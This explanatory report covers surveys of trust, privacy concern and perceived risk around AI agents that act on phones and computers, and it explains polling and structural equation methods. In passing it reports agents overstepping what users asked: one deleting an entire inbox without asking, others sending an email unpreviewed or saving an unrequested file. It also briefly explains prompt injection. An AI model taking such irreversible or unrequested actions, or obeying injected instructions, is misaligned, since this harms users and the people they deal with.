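# User Trust and Perceived Risk in AI Agents That Act on Personal Devices: What Surveys Find

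## What these agents do and what surveys measure about them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps toward a user's goal by operating software, not only by producing text. Such agents reached ordinary phones and computers in 2025 and 2026. They read files, send messages, fill in forms and put goods in shopping baskets, often while the device's owner does something else. Researchers have since asked people how far they trust these agents, what they fear from them and whether they intend to use them. They have used opinion polls, questionnaires and experiments in which people try an agent and then rate it. Readers can easily misinterpret the answers if they don't know what the agent could do and exactly what the researchers asked.

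A chatbot and an agent may run on the same large language model, a system trained to produce text. A chatbot's reply stays on the screen until the user does something with it, whereas an agent's software executes part of the model's output as commands. According to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model needs planning (breaking a goal into steps and revising them along the way), memory that lasts beyond a single exchange, and tools such as a browser or a mail program to work this way.

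### One request, step by step

Suppose a student wants to ask a professor to clarify something about a project, and the details are in her meeting notes. With a chatbot, she would find the notes, paste them in, read the draft, copy it into her mail program and send it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave this task to an agent called OpenClaw in *Assistant or Actor?*, a laboratory study with 20 students.

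OpenClaw is open-source software that people install on their own computer or on a server they control. A foundation funded by donations looks after the project. According to the project, users give OpenClaw instructions through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, and choose which company's language model it works with. Typical uses include summarizing the inbox and calendar, drafting emails, setting reminders and filling in web forms.

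The student types her request. A program called the gateway, which runs continuously on the host machine, receives it, and the software passes it to the language model along with the earlier conversation and a list of the tools the model may use. The model responds with a command to open the notes. The software opens them and returns the text, the model issues a command to open a project file, and the loop continues until the model has enough material for a draft. The model then issues a command to send the email. In the study, OpenClaw sent the email without showing the student a preview, and no one can recall an email once it has reached the professor.

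OpenClaw's *Memory overview* explains that the agent stores its memory in plain text files in a folder on the machine, and that the model can later use only what the software saved there. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, outside model providers also receive the messages their models process, and chat platforms store the messages that pass through them. A user who runs the model at home keeps the prompts at home, but the chat messages still go through the chat company's servers.

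An agent asked to handle one email could also reach the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, the calendar and nearby files if it has broad access to the account. Jin and colleagues make this point about the similar case of answering a single message. They also describe how harmless requests add up. If someone asks for help with a doctor's appointment, then a dinner menu, then the tone of a letter, the result may be a stored profile that reveals more about them than any single request.

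### Local, browser and phone agents

OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware and can reach whatever the user connects to it. Other agents work inside a browser or on a desktop. *Claude in Chrome*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's browser extension, which reads the open page and then clicks, types or fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. Google's Gemini gained a similar ability on Mac computers in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini Can Now Control Mac Devices on Users’ Behalf* (2026) reports that Google suggests using it, for example, to go through a folder of clothing photos and prepare the items for sale on resale websites.

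On phones, Gemini taps and scrolls through other companies' apps. It works in a "virtual phone", a separate environment on the device that the user can watch, stop or take over (Google, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*). In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had it compare airport rides, fill a grocery basket and repeat an old coffee order. He had to give permission once for each app, and Gemini left the final payment to him.

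These products differ considerably in autonomy, meaning how far an agent acts without asking the user first. Much of the difference comes from the permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three settings. Under manual approval, the user agrees to a plan that names the websites Claude will visit. Under automatic approval, Claude checks its own actions for safety and interrupts less often. The third setting removes both the prompts and the automatic check. The rules can be unclear even to someone who looks them up, because the guide lists purchases among the things Claude may never do, while the product page lists them as requiring the user's approval.

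If a survey question about "AI agents" doesn't name a product, respondents have to imagine one. One person may think of a phone assistant that stops before paying for a purchase, while another may think of a program that sends emails without asking first.

### What gives rise to the questions

Access to personal data is the most obvious source of worry, and it goes beyond the files an agent opens. During a test phase of the phone feature, 9to5Google found a notice in which Google said that trained reviewers look at screenshots of Gemini's work in apps if the user has left a certain activity setting on. Users are unlikely to guess this from watching Gemini order coffee.

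Agents can also take actions that cannot be undone, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake would only produce bad text. Jin and colleagues cite a case in which an agent's software shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limits and dropped the safety instructions. The agent then deleted the user's entire email inbox without asking.

Agents' actions also affect people other than the user. A professor receives the email a student's agent sends, whether or not the student would have approved it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, studied this kind of exposure in an experiment where an agent spoke for the participant in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives and could reveal things the participant wanted to keep from them. Only the user fills in the questionnaire in such studies,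 so they don't measure what the colleagues or relatives would think of the agent's involvement.

Finally, the user does not see every step. In another of the students' tasks, OpenClaw drew up a schedule and also saved it as a new file, without mentioning the file. Such an action may be harmless and still count as overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for.

### The attitudes and how researchers ask about them

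Questionnaires measure these worries as separate attitudes. Most of the examples below come from *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework* (Du, 2026), a survey of 436 people who had used OpenClaw. The items on trust and perceived control come from the group-chat experiment.

| Attitude | Meaning | Sample item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
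| Trust | Willingness to rely on the agent | "This AI agent is dependable." | Zhang and colleagues |
| Distrust | Scepticism or unease about relying on it | "I feel uneasy about depending on OpenClaw to perform tasks." | Du |
| Perceived risk | Expectation that use may lead to harm or unexpected problems | "Relying on OpenClaw could lead to unexpected problems." | Du |
| Privacy concern | Worry about what personal data the agent collects, uses or passes on | "I am concerned about how OpenClaw uses my personal data." | Du |
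| Opacity | Sense that it is unclear how the agent reaches its decisions | "The decision-making process of OpenClaw is unclear to me." | Du |
| Perceived control | Sense of being able to direct or stop what the agent does | "I believe I can control my personal information provided to this AI agent." | Zhang and colleagues |
| Intention to use | Stated plan to start or continue using the agent | "I intend to continue using OpenClaw in the future." | Du |

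The wording of survey items shows what they measure better than their label does. The perceived-control items in the group-chat experiment deal only with personal information, so they do not measure whether people felt able to stop the agent halfway. Du's opacity items measure whether people understand how OpenClaw arrives at its results. Pochampally and colleagues measured transparency differently, by asking whether participants understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. A student may know that an agent is about to send an email without knowing how a language model works.

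Low trust is also different from high perceived risk. Trust concerns the agent, while perceived risk concerns the possible consequences of using it, which also depend on the task and on other people. A student may think the agent writes excellent emails but still consider it risky to let it write to her professor, or she may think it careless but still let it sort old receipts. Attackers add to the risk even if the agent is no worse at its job. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the agent may obey them when it reads them. In the OpenClaw study, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw more capable than ordinary chatbots after their sessions, and 18 rated it riskier.

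Perceived risk and distrust are somewhat related, but they call for different remedies. In Du's survey their correlation was 0.60, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A better model may raise trust, but users still can't recall an email once it is sent. Showing them a preview before sending lowers that risk, even though it doesn't improve the draft.

Distrust is also different from a lack of trust, since a person who knows nothing about an agent may neither trust nor suspect it. Du measured distrust but not trust. Zhang and colleagues combined the two in one trust scale, which includes both "I can trust this AI agent" and "This AI agent is deceptive". The scale also includes "This AI agent's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome", which is close to what Du calls perceived risk. A fall in trust on that scale may therefore be partly a rise in perceived risk, so it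 should be compared cautiously with scores from questionnaires that measure trust and perceived risk separately.

### Scales, averages and intervals

Du's respondents rated three statements for each attitude, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers usually report the mean (the average score) and the standard deviation (how widely the answers spread around the mean). If everybody in a group answers 3, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0. If half answer 1 and half answer 5, the mean is still 3, although nobody gave that answer, and the standard deviation is 2.

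Du reports a mean privacy concern score of 3.21, with a standard deviation of 0.82. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the typical respondent was close to neutral, and about two-thirds scored between 2.4 and 4.0.

A score like 3.21 means little without its scale. Zhang and colleagues measured privacy concern with one question and seven possible answers, from "not at all" to "extremely". A 3 there means "somewhat" concerned, whereas on Du's scale it means neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Averaging the answers also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, a convention that may not match how people use the scale.

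Any sample can differ by chance from the population it came from. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for this. If researchers drew many random samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true value. For a mean in a large sample the calculation is

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation ÷ √number of respondents).

Du's mean for privacy concern is 3.21, with an interval from 3.13 to 3.29. In the study with 20 students, the mean trust rating after a simple file search was 3.90, with a standard deviation of 0.72. With a multiplier of 2.09 for so small a group, the interval is 3.56 to 4.24, more than four times as wide as Du's even though the answers varied less. Sample size also affects the margin for percentages. For a result near 50%, it is about 3 percentage points either way in a random sample of 1,000 people and about 6 points in one of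 289.

### Who answers

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes a random sample of the population in question, which most studies of AI agents do not have.

In a random national sample, researchers select people by chance from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its survey panel this way. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew's 2025 finding that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A finding from such a sample can represent the whole country, but this one is about AI in general, not agents.

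Zhang and colleagues recruited 450 US participants through Prolific, an online panel of people who sign up to answer surveys for money, and paid each $2.80 for 12 to 15 minutes. At least a bachelor's degree was held by 68% of them, and only 4% were 65 or older, while roughly a fifth of US adults are that old. This skew matters less in an experiment, where researchers randomly assign people to different versions of an agent and compare the groups, than in estimating what share of the public would use the agent. The 289 US adults whom Wheeler and colleagues surveyed do not represent the whole public either, because all of them had prior experience with AI.

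Du surveyed an even narrower group, admitting only people who had already used OpenClaw and recruiting them through an online survey platform and AI tool communities. More than half were under 30, and 59% had a postgraduate degree. These respondents could judge a real product from experience, which most of the public cannot yet do. But the survey excluded anyone who had decided against installing OpenClaw because of privacy worries, so the mean of 3.21 probably understates the concern of people who are still deciding whether to let an agent onto their devices.

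## How willing people say they are to let an agent act

National polls include people whom a survey of OpenClaw users misses, such as those who considered an agent and decided against it. In the US polls from 2025 and 2026, most respondents would not let AI act for them unsupervised. Yet published figures for willingness or trust range from 9% to 74%. Much of that spread exists because pollsters asked about different kinds of help under different conditions.

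### Independent polls

A YouGov poll conducted June 26–29, 2026, asked 1,126 US adult citizens which tasks they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Some of the tasks resemble what agents on people's phones do, though the poll did not ask about those agents specifically. It found that 28% would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase, and the same share would let it handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them. No other task in the general part of the poll drew more support. Majorities rejected higher-stakes tasks, with 65% saying they would definitely not let AI fly a plane they were on and 55% saying the same about representing them in a legal dispute.

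The 28% for messages is a large share relative to how many people are open to AI writing their emails at all. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult citizens, 20% had used AI to write an email to someone, another 23% would consider it, and 52% would not. So only about 43% were open to AI writing an email, even one they could read before sending. This comparison is rough because the two polls had different respondents.

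Unlike the two YouGov polls, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, used the word "agent". The research organisation NORC questioned 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025, using a panel that it recruits by randomly selecting households. Respondents first read that AI agents can "make decisions and take actions for you", based on goals and changing circumstances, not just fixed rules. One of the two examples was an agent that notices a low bank balance and moves money from savings.

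Respondents then rated their comfort with five actions that an agent would take "without needing your approval each time". The share who felt somewhat or very uncomfortable was

- 56% for switching them to cheaper insurance or credit,
- 57% for moving money between accounts to avoid fees,
- 62% for buying and selling investments,
- 64% for buying routine products that were running low, and
- 74% for applying for a loan or credit card.

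Even for the transfers, only 32% were comfortable, and 11% were unsure. But someone who feels "somewhat uncomfortable" about an agent moving their money might still turn it on to save the fees, so subtracting the percentage who were uncomfortable from 100 doesn't give a figure comparable to YouGov's for willingness.

### Personal data, and how rarely agents come to mind

A larger share of people worry about their personal data than said they were willing to let an agent act in any of these surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. When asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more or less secure, 71% said less secure, 3% said more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure.

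A second random-sample panel gave almost the same result. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 69% expected AI to have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 6% expected a positive one. Of the 13 areas of life the center asked about across two waves, privacy had the worst balance of positive and negative answers.

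These questions were about AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking of hacked companies or chatbots that store conversations. The 71% does not measure how many Americans fear an agent reading their files, but it suggests that many people asked to give an agent access to their mailbox will already expect AI to make their data less safe.

The Pew Research Center (2026) also asked, as an open question, what type of AI first comes to mind. Chatbots came first for 29% of respondents, robots or science fiction for 8%, virtual assistants for 2% and AI agents for less than 0.5%. Polls about "AI" therefore largely measure views of chatbots. Many respondents probably think of a chatbot even when asked about "AI agents", unless the pollster explains the term.

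### Surveys by companies with an interest in the answer

Most published figures on agents that shop or pay come from companies that sell related products or services. The figures can still be accurate, but the companies' commercial interest affects which questions they ask and which results they headline.

SEON, which sells fraud detection software to businesses, surveyed 2,026 US adults online and weighted the answers to match the US population (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). It found that 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested, and 32% would share no information with an agent.

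*As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (EY, 2026) reports that 16% of the 18,152 people surveyed in 23 markets had used AI that acted on their behalf, without human intervention, in the past six months. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, advises companies on adopting AI, and its report urges business leaders to prepare for the shift to such AI.

The highest figure comes from Accenture, a consulting firm that advises retailers and brands on selling through agents. For *Talk to my AI agent*, Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries in January 2026. They report that 74% would trust a personal AI agent over their best friend to buy something for them, and that 9% were open to an agent that starts and completes purchases by itself.

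Other commercial surveys mostly find less willingness to let agents handle payment. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters of online adults surveyed in the US, UK and Canada were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase autonomously, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. SecurityBrief UK describes a survey of 1,750 consumers in five European countries in which 50.1% would not trust an agent with their card details. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, which draws on a survey of 2,299 US adults, describes consumers who set firm limits on autonomy where money is concerned, although its headline makes them sound eager.

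### What respondents took an agent to be

Reported use of agents depends heavily on the definition. SEON found that 68% use them weekly, EY found that 16% had used them in a six-month period, and Consumer Reports found that 1% had ever used them for financial services.

SEON's figure is hard to believe if "agent" means software that operates other software for the user. In Pew's February survey, 49% of US adults used a chatbot at all. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults, conducted in July and August 2026, in which 68% used AI for personal purposes at any frequency. SEON's share of weekly agent users would then be as large as the share of all personal AI users in the Rutgers survey. Bacudo's article doesn't define "agent", and the most likely explanation is that many respondents counted ChatGPT or a voice assistant.

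EY's 16% uses a stricter condition because the AI had to act without human intervention. But its examples go well beyond agents on personal devices, and include riding in a self-driving vehicle or taxi (9%), having AI refill a shopping cart and make purchases (11%) and letting AI carry out banking tasks (11%). Someone with an ordinary repeat order could plausibly have said yes to the shopping example.

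Consumer Reports tried to rule out such answers by telling respondents not to count automatic transfers on a fixed schedule or retirement funds that adjust themselves by date. Just 1% then said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and 29% were unsure. When asked what they had used, most of the 1% described routine automation such as overdraft protection and fraud alerts. Since this confusion persisted despite a careful definition, surveys with looser definitions, such as EY's, very likely contain much more of it.

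A clear definition of an agent may still leave out who runs it. Wright and colleagues define an agent as software that acts for the consumer within set permissions, and they found that consumers were more than twice as likely to trust an agent owned by a brand or retailer as one from an AI company's platform. Visa reports a similar effect from a Harris Poll it commissioned in May 2026, in which 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments, but 61% did when Visa secured the transaction. The second question added both a safeguard and a familiar name, so the poll can't show which of them raised trust. Visa also has a commercial interest in publishing this result because it sells payment security.

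### Whether the user keeps the final say

The Accenture survey shows what happens to support as the user gives up control, because it put several levels of delegation to the same respondents. At the first, the agent carries out a specific instruction, such as organising a return or reordering a product. At the second, it chooses a product within a budget and stated preferences, and the user approves the choice before paying. At the third, it starts and completes the purchase within set limits. Support was 74%, 32% and 9%. (This 74% is a separate result from the one about the best friend.)

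| Survey | What the AI would do | What the user keeps | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 16 countries | Carry out a specific instruction | The decision | 74% |
| Wright and colleagues, 16 countries | Choose a product within a budget and preferences | Approval before payment | 32% |
| YouGov, US | Negotiate the price of a major purchase | No review or oversight | 28% |
| EY, 23 markets | Shop for household items on its own | Not specified | 19% |
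| Wright and colleagues, 16 countries | Start and complete a purchase | Limits set in advance | 9% |

Support falls most, by 42 percentage points, between the first two levels, when the agent begins to choose the product, even though the user can still refuse it. It falls another 23 points when the user no longer approves the purchase before payment. People may object to losing the choice at least as much as to the risk of an unwanted charge, although the survey did not vary the two separately.

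Gartner (2026), a business research company, surveyed 322 US consumers in January and found that at most 11% were willing to let AI make purchase decisions, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. This figure is near the bottom of this range.

Wright and colleagues also scored the answers about each stage of shopping from 0 to 1. An answer scored 0 if the respondent would not involve an agent at that stage, one-third if they would work alongside it, two-thirds if they would let it work alone but check before it acts, and 1 if they would leave the stage to it entirely. The average scores all lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.55, between working alongside the agent and checking its work. Averages like these could also come from a mix of enthusiasts and people who would not use an agent at all.

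Reported willingness depends on the answer options as well as the task. When EY asked about household shopping, 19% of respondents preferred AI that acts by itself, 46% preferred AI as an assistant and 36% would not use it. Without the assistant option, some of the 46% would have had to say yes or no to autonomous shopping.

Two US polls about loans suggest how large this effect can be. YouGov found that 25% were definitely or probably willing to let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they were approved for a mortgage or loan. In the Rutgers survey a few weeks later, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on loans without human supervision. Rutgers also distinguished AI that assists from AI that decides, and 34% would accept assistance in hiring decisions. YouGov asked only how willing people were to let AI decide, so those who mildly favored some AI involvement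 may have answered "probably". A real difference in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because both polls used online panels of volunteers in the same summer.

### How 74% and 28% can both be right

Differences between the two surveys explain most of the apparent conflict between Accenture's 74% for the best friend and YouGov's 28% for the major purchase.

The 74% figure compares people's trust in an agent and in their best friend as buyers, but doesn't measure how much they trust either. For example, a woman who needs a laptop might trust an agent to buy it at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her best friend, who knows nothing about laptops, at 2. She would be counted in the 74%, and could also sensibly tell YouGov that she doesn't want AI handling a major purchase unsupervised. Wright and colleagues do not print the question's wording or answer options. If respondents could not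 answer "neither" or "both equally", people with little trust in either had to pick one.

The statement about the best friend also doesn't specify whether the user would see the purchase before paying, whereas YouGov's question ruled out any review. In Accenture's survey, 74% preferred the agent to their friend, but only 9% would let an agent buy on its own. At least 65% of all respondents therefore preferred the agent but would not let it buy on its own, even if all of the 9% were also among the 74%. By the same reasoning, at least 42% trusted the agent more than their friend but would not let it choose a product even with a check before payment.

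When the agent acts without the user's approval, Accenture's respondents look more cautious than YouGov's, with 9% willing to allow it compared with 28%. The tasks explain part of this gap, because YouGov asked about negotiating a price, which comes before buying anything, while Accenture's third level covers the whole purchase. Wright and colleagues found that consumers were most open to autonomy in negotiation and in post-purchase tasks such as returns. YouGov's 28% also includes people who answered "probably".

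The last difference is the countries surveyed. YouGov polled Americans, while Accenture's 16 countries include India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and Wright and colleagues give no separate US result for the best-friend question. EY's survey suggests that Accenture's mix of countries raises the 74%. The share of people who had used AI that acts for them was 24% in EY's "pioneer" markets, 13% in its middle group and 11% in its lowest. EY counts India, Brazil, China, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, all of which Accenture surveyed, as pioneers, and puts the US in the middle group. Part of the gap between groups arises because autonomous use was one of EY's three criteria for sorting the markets. EY's samples in India, China and Brazil also represent only people with internet access.

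News reports can widen the gap further. The Diplomat Bucharest (2026) reports that 74% would trust an agent more than a friend's recommendation, under a headline about consumers who are ready to let an agent shop for them. The comparison doesn't support that headline, because a recommendation leaves the purchase to the user, and people can trust an agent more than a friend's recommendation without being ready to let it shop. The Accenture figure that applies to agents that buy by themselves is the 9%.

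### When the answer changes within a few months

Riskified, a company that helps online shops manage fraud, has published surveys on shopping agents in successive quarters. HomePage News' *Consumer Trust Lagging Adoption for Agentic AI* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 55% of consumers in the US and UK were not comfortable with agents making purchases for them, so at most 45% were. In the previous quarter's survey, 70% had been at least somewhat comfortable (Digital Transactions, 2026).

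A fall of 25 points or more in about three months would be remarkable. General attitudes to AI moved far less in the Annenberg survey, which interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could easily be chance. Opinion on a particular issue can move quickly, as when opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in the same period. But a change in Riskified's questions, answer options or sample is a more likely cause of the drop than a sudden loss of confidence, so it would be unwise to cite the two figures as a trend.

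### Surveys about phone agents

National pollsters have rarely asked about agents that operate a phone. The surveys connected with two phone-agent projects are small, with 71 respondents for UIAnchor and 25 for See-Control. Even if the samples were random, the margin of error for a result near 50% would be about 12 percentage points either way for UIAnchor and 20 for See-Control.

Surveys of this size can alert designers to a worry their team hadn't thought of, but not establish how common it is among phone owners. The best available substitute for a direct estimate is YouGov's question about calls and messages, although it doesn't mention apps, screens or access to other data on the phone.

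### Age and experience with AI

Younger adults are more willing to delegate purchases. In a February 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,500 US adults, cited in Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*, 27% of Generation Z (born 1997–2012) said they would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval. The figure was 4% among Generation X (born 1965–1980) and younger Baby Boomers.

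In SEON's survey, Millennials, the generation between X and Z, were the least uncomfortable with an agent using their card, at 34%, compared with 47% of Generation Z, 52% of Generation X and 65% of Baby Boomers. But in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), a national poll of 1,090 adults in November 2025, people aged 30 to 44, who are mostly Millennials, had the least trust in information from AI. In that group, 42% had some or a lot of trust, compared with 55% of adults under 30. Trusting information from AI is a different judgement from letting an agent use a credit card, so age differences in one can't be used to infer age differences in the other.

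Gottfried and colleagues found that young adults were more likely than older adults to use chatbots, but also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots and 48% expected AI to affect society negatively, compared with 23% and 35% of those 65 and older.

Differences by experience with AI are larger than most of the differences by age. In YouGov's June poll, 52% of people who used AI tools at least daily said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used them. Among parents, 71% of daily users and 17% of those who never used AI were willing to let it monitor their child's phone and messages and alert them to problems. NORC found that 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in the information AI provides, compared with 20% of people who never used AI in their personal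 lives.

NORC suggests that familiarity with AI increases confidence in it, but it is just as plausible that trusting AI leads people to use it daily. A single poll can't show which explanation is right. Daily users may also differ from other people in age, income or education, all of which are related to trust in NORC's data.

Whatever the cause, the gap makes a poll's overall result sensitive to who answers it. Take an imaginary sample that contains only daily users and people who never use AI, with the rates YouGov found. If 20% are daily users, total support for AI negotiating a purchase is

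0.20 × 52% + 0.80 × 8% ≈ 17%.

If 60% of the sample are daily users, about 34% of the sample are willing to let an agent act. Willingness within each group is the same in both samples, and only the share of daily users differs. Measured willingness can therefore be twice as high in an online panel with many keen AI users as in a more typical one, unless the pollster corrects for AI use as well as for age and sex.

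Experience makes much less difference when money and data are involved. Consumer Reports found that 47% of recent chatbot users would be very comfortable with AI telling them the fastest way home in traffic, compared with 25% of other respondents. For an algorithm that sets their insurance premium using data from their car, the figures were 6% and 4%. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, close to the 50% of all adults who were.

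The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month expected it to harm personal privacy and data security, as did 68% of those who had not used it. Many daily users who are willing to let AI negotiate for them probably also expect it to make their data less safe.

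## How privacy concern, opacity and perceived risk relate to the intention to keep using an agent

In the polls, people who used AI almost every day were about as likely as non-users to expect it to harm privacy. So worry doesn't keep everyone away from AI, but it could still make some users less keen to continue. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people how worried they are, what they gain from an agent and whether they plan to keep using it. Du did this for OpenClaw in a survey published in March 2026.

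### Who answered and what they said

Du recruited the 436 OpenClaw users through the survey platform Credamo and online AI communities. Of these users, 63% were men. Students made up 42% of the sample, academics or researchers 21%, and people working in industry 37%.

Each respondent rated 27 statements, three for each of nine scales. Besides the worries, distrust and intention to use, Du asked about three benefits: personalisation (OpenClaw adapts to the user), intelligence (it understands requests and decides sensibly) and relative advantage (it works better than the alternatives). The ninth scale, which Du labels "attitude", measures general liking for OpenClaw.

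| Scale | One of the three statements | Mean (1–5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | "OpenClaw can make appropriate decisions when completing tasks." | 3.92 | 0.69 |
| Intention to use | "I will actively consider using OpenClaw for future tasks." | 3.90 | 0.70 |
| Liking | "Overall, I like the idea of using OpenClaw." | 3.87 | 0.68 |
| Relative advantage | "Using OpenClaw enhances my overall productivity." | 3.85 | 0.73 |
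| Personalisation | "OpenClaw adjusts its services according to my preferences." | 3.78 | 0.71 |
| Opacity | "I find it difficult to understand how OpenClaw generates its outputs." | 3.34 | 0.79 |
| Privacy concern | "I am concerned about the amount of personal information OpenClaw collects." | 3.21 | 0.82 |
| Perceived risk | "I am concerned that OpenClaw may produce incorrect or harmful outcomes." | 3.18 | 0.76 |
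| Distrust | "I feel sceptical about relying on OpenClaw." | 2.94 | 0.81 |

On average, respondents intended to keep using OpenClaw, but they also leaned slightly toward agreeing with the statements about privacy concern, opacity and perceived risk. These answers are compatible partly because one of the risk statements is "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks", which a satisfied user could accept without feeling uneasy. Distrust was the only scale with a mean below the midpoint of 3.

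### Beliefs, feelings and plans

Du's model follows the Cognition–Affect–Conation framework from social psychology, in which beliefs about a thing (cognition) give rise to feelings (affect), which lead to an intention (conation). For example, the student who let OpenClaw write to her professor may believe that it exposes her mail to outsiders, therefore feel uneasy about relying on it, and so be less inclined to use it next term. She may also believe that it saves her an hour a week, like it for that, and be more inclined to continue.

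Du models privacy concern, opacity and perceived risk as beliefs that affect distrust, and personalisation, intelligence and relative advantage as beliefs that affect liking. Only distrust and liking directly affect the intention to keep using OpenClaw. The model therefore doesn't allow for a privacy concern that makes someone like OpenClaw less, or that makes someone who trusts it stop using it.

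The division into beliefs and feelings is debatable. All three privacy statements begin with "I am concerned", which sounds more like a feeling than a belief. One of the distrust statements, "I am uncertain about the reliability of OpenClaw", could equally express a belief. That statement is also close in meaning to the risk statement about incorrect or harmful outcomes, so perceived risk and distrust may be linked partly because Du asked nearly the same thing twice.

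### How structural equation modelling works

Du estimated the links using structural equation modelling, a statistical method for studying attitudes that researchers can't observe directly and that may affect one another in several steps.

Du measures privacy concern with three statements about how much data OpenClaw collects, how it uses the data and how well it protects them. A single answer is an unreliable guide to an attitude, because a respondent may misread a statement or tick the wrong box. The statistical software therefore treats what the three answers have in common as privacy concern and the rest of each answer as error. A statement's loading measures how closely its answers follow the common part. For the statement on data use it is 0.88, and its square is 0.77, so privacy concern accounts for about 77% of the variation in those answers. Du's 27 loadings all lie between 0.79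 and 0.92, above the usual minimum of 0.70. High loadings show that answers to the three statements vary together, but not that the statements measure privacy concern specifically, because general nervousness about new software could also produce high loadings.

The next step links the attitudes through equations. Du's results amount to three:

- distrust = 0.24 × privacy concern + 0.19 × opacity + 0.28 × perceived risk + remainder
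- liking = 0.21 × personalisation + 0.27 × intelligence + 0.32 × relative advantage + remainder
- intention = 0.49 × liking − 0.22 × distrust + remainder

Each attitude is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The numbers in front of the attitudes are the path coefficients, and the remainder is what the model does not explain. If two users find OpenClaw equally opaque and equally risky, but one is a standard deviation more concerned about privacy, the model predicts that this user's distrust is 0.24 standard deviations higher.

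Privacy concern and distrust correlate at 0.55 in Du's data, but the path coefficient between them is only 0.24. The coefficient is smaller because the model also accounts for perceived risk and opacity. People who worry about privacy tend to see more risk (a correlation of 0.49) and more opacity (0.46), and both are also associated with distrust.

The software estimates all the loadings and coefficients together, so distrust can be the outcome in one equation and a predictor in another. It calculates how strongly the 27 answers should correlate for a given set of values, and searches for the values that bring these predictions closest to the real data.

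Fit measures describe how close the predictions came. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between a predicted correlation and the real one. Du reports 0.049, and researchers usually accept anything below 0.08. The CFI compares the model with one in which all the answers are unrelated. A perfect model scores 1, the usual minimum is 0.90, and Du's model scores 0.93. The RMSEA, which also accounts for the model's complexity, is 0.054 against a usual limit of 0.08. The model therefore fits acceptably, so its equations could have produced answers much like the real ones, though quite different equations might have done so too.

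All eight coefficients are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce links this strong if no link existed. The evidence is weakest for opacity, whose link to distrust has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.35. The interval is 0.10 to 0.38 for privacy concern and 0.14 to 0.42 for perceived risk. Perceived risk has the largest coefficient, but the intervals overlap too much to establish which of the three worries is most strongly linked to distrust.

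### What the worries and the benefits add up to

Because Du's model connects worries to intention only through distrust, it is a model of mediation, in which one factor affects another through a third. The size of such an indirect effect is the product of the two links. For privacy concern it is

0.24 × (−0.22) ≈ −0.05.

Du doesn't report these products, but anyone can work them out from the published coefficients. An approximate margin of error is available too, because Du gives the standard error of every link. If the two links are a and b, the standard error of their product is about

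√(a² × SE(b)² + b² × SE(a)²).

For privacy concern both standard errors are 0.07, so the result is about 0.023 and the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to −0.01.

| Belief | Link to the feeling | Link from the feeling to intention | Indirect effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 0.24 (distrust) | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.10 to −0.01 |
| Opacity | 0.19 (distrust) | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.00 |
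| Perceived risk | 0.28 (distrust) | −0.22 | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| Personalisation | 0.21 (liking) | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Intelligence | 0.27 (liking) | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
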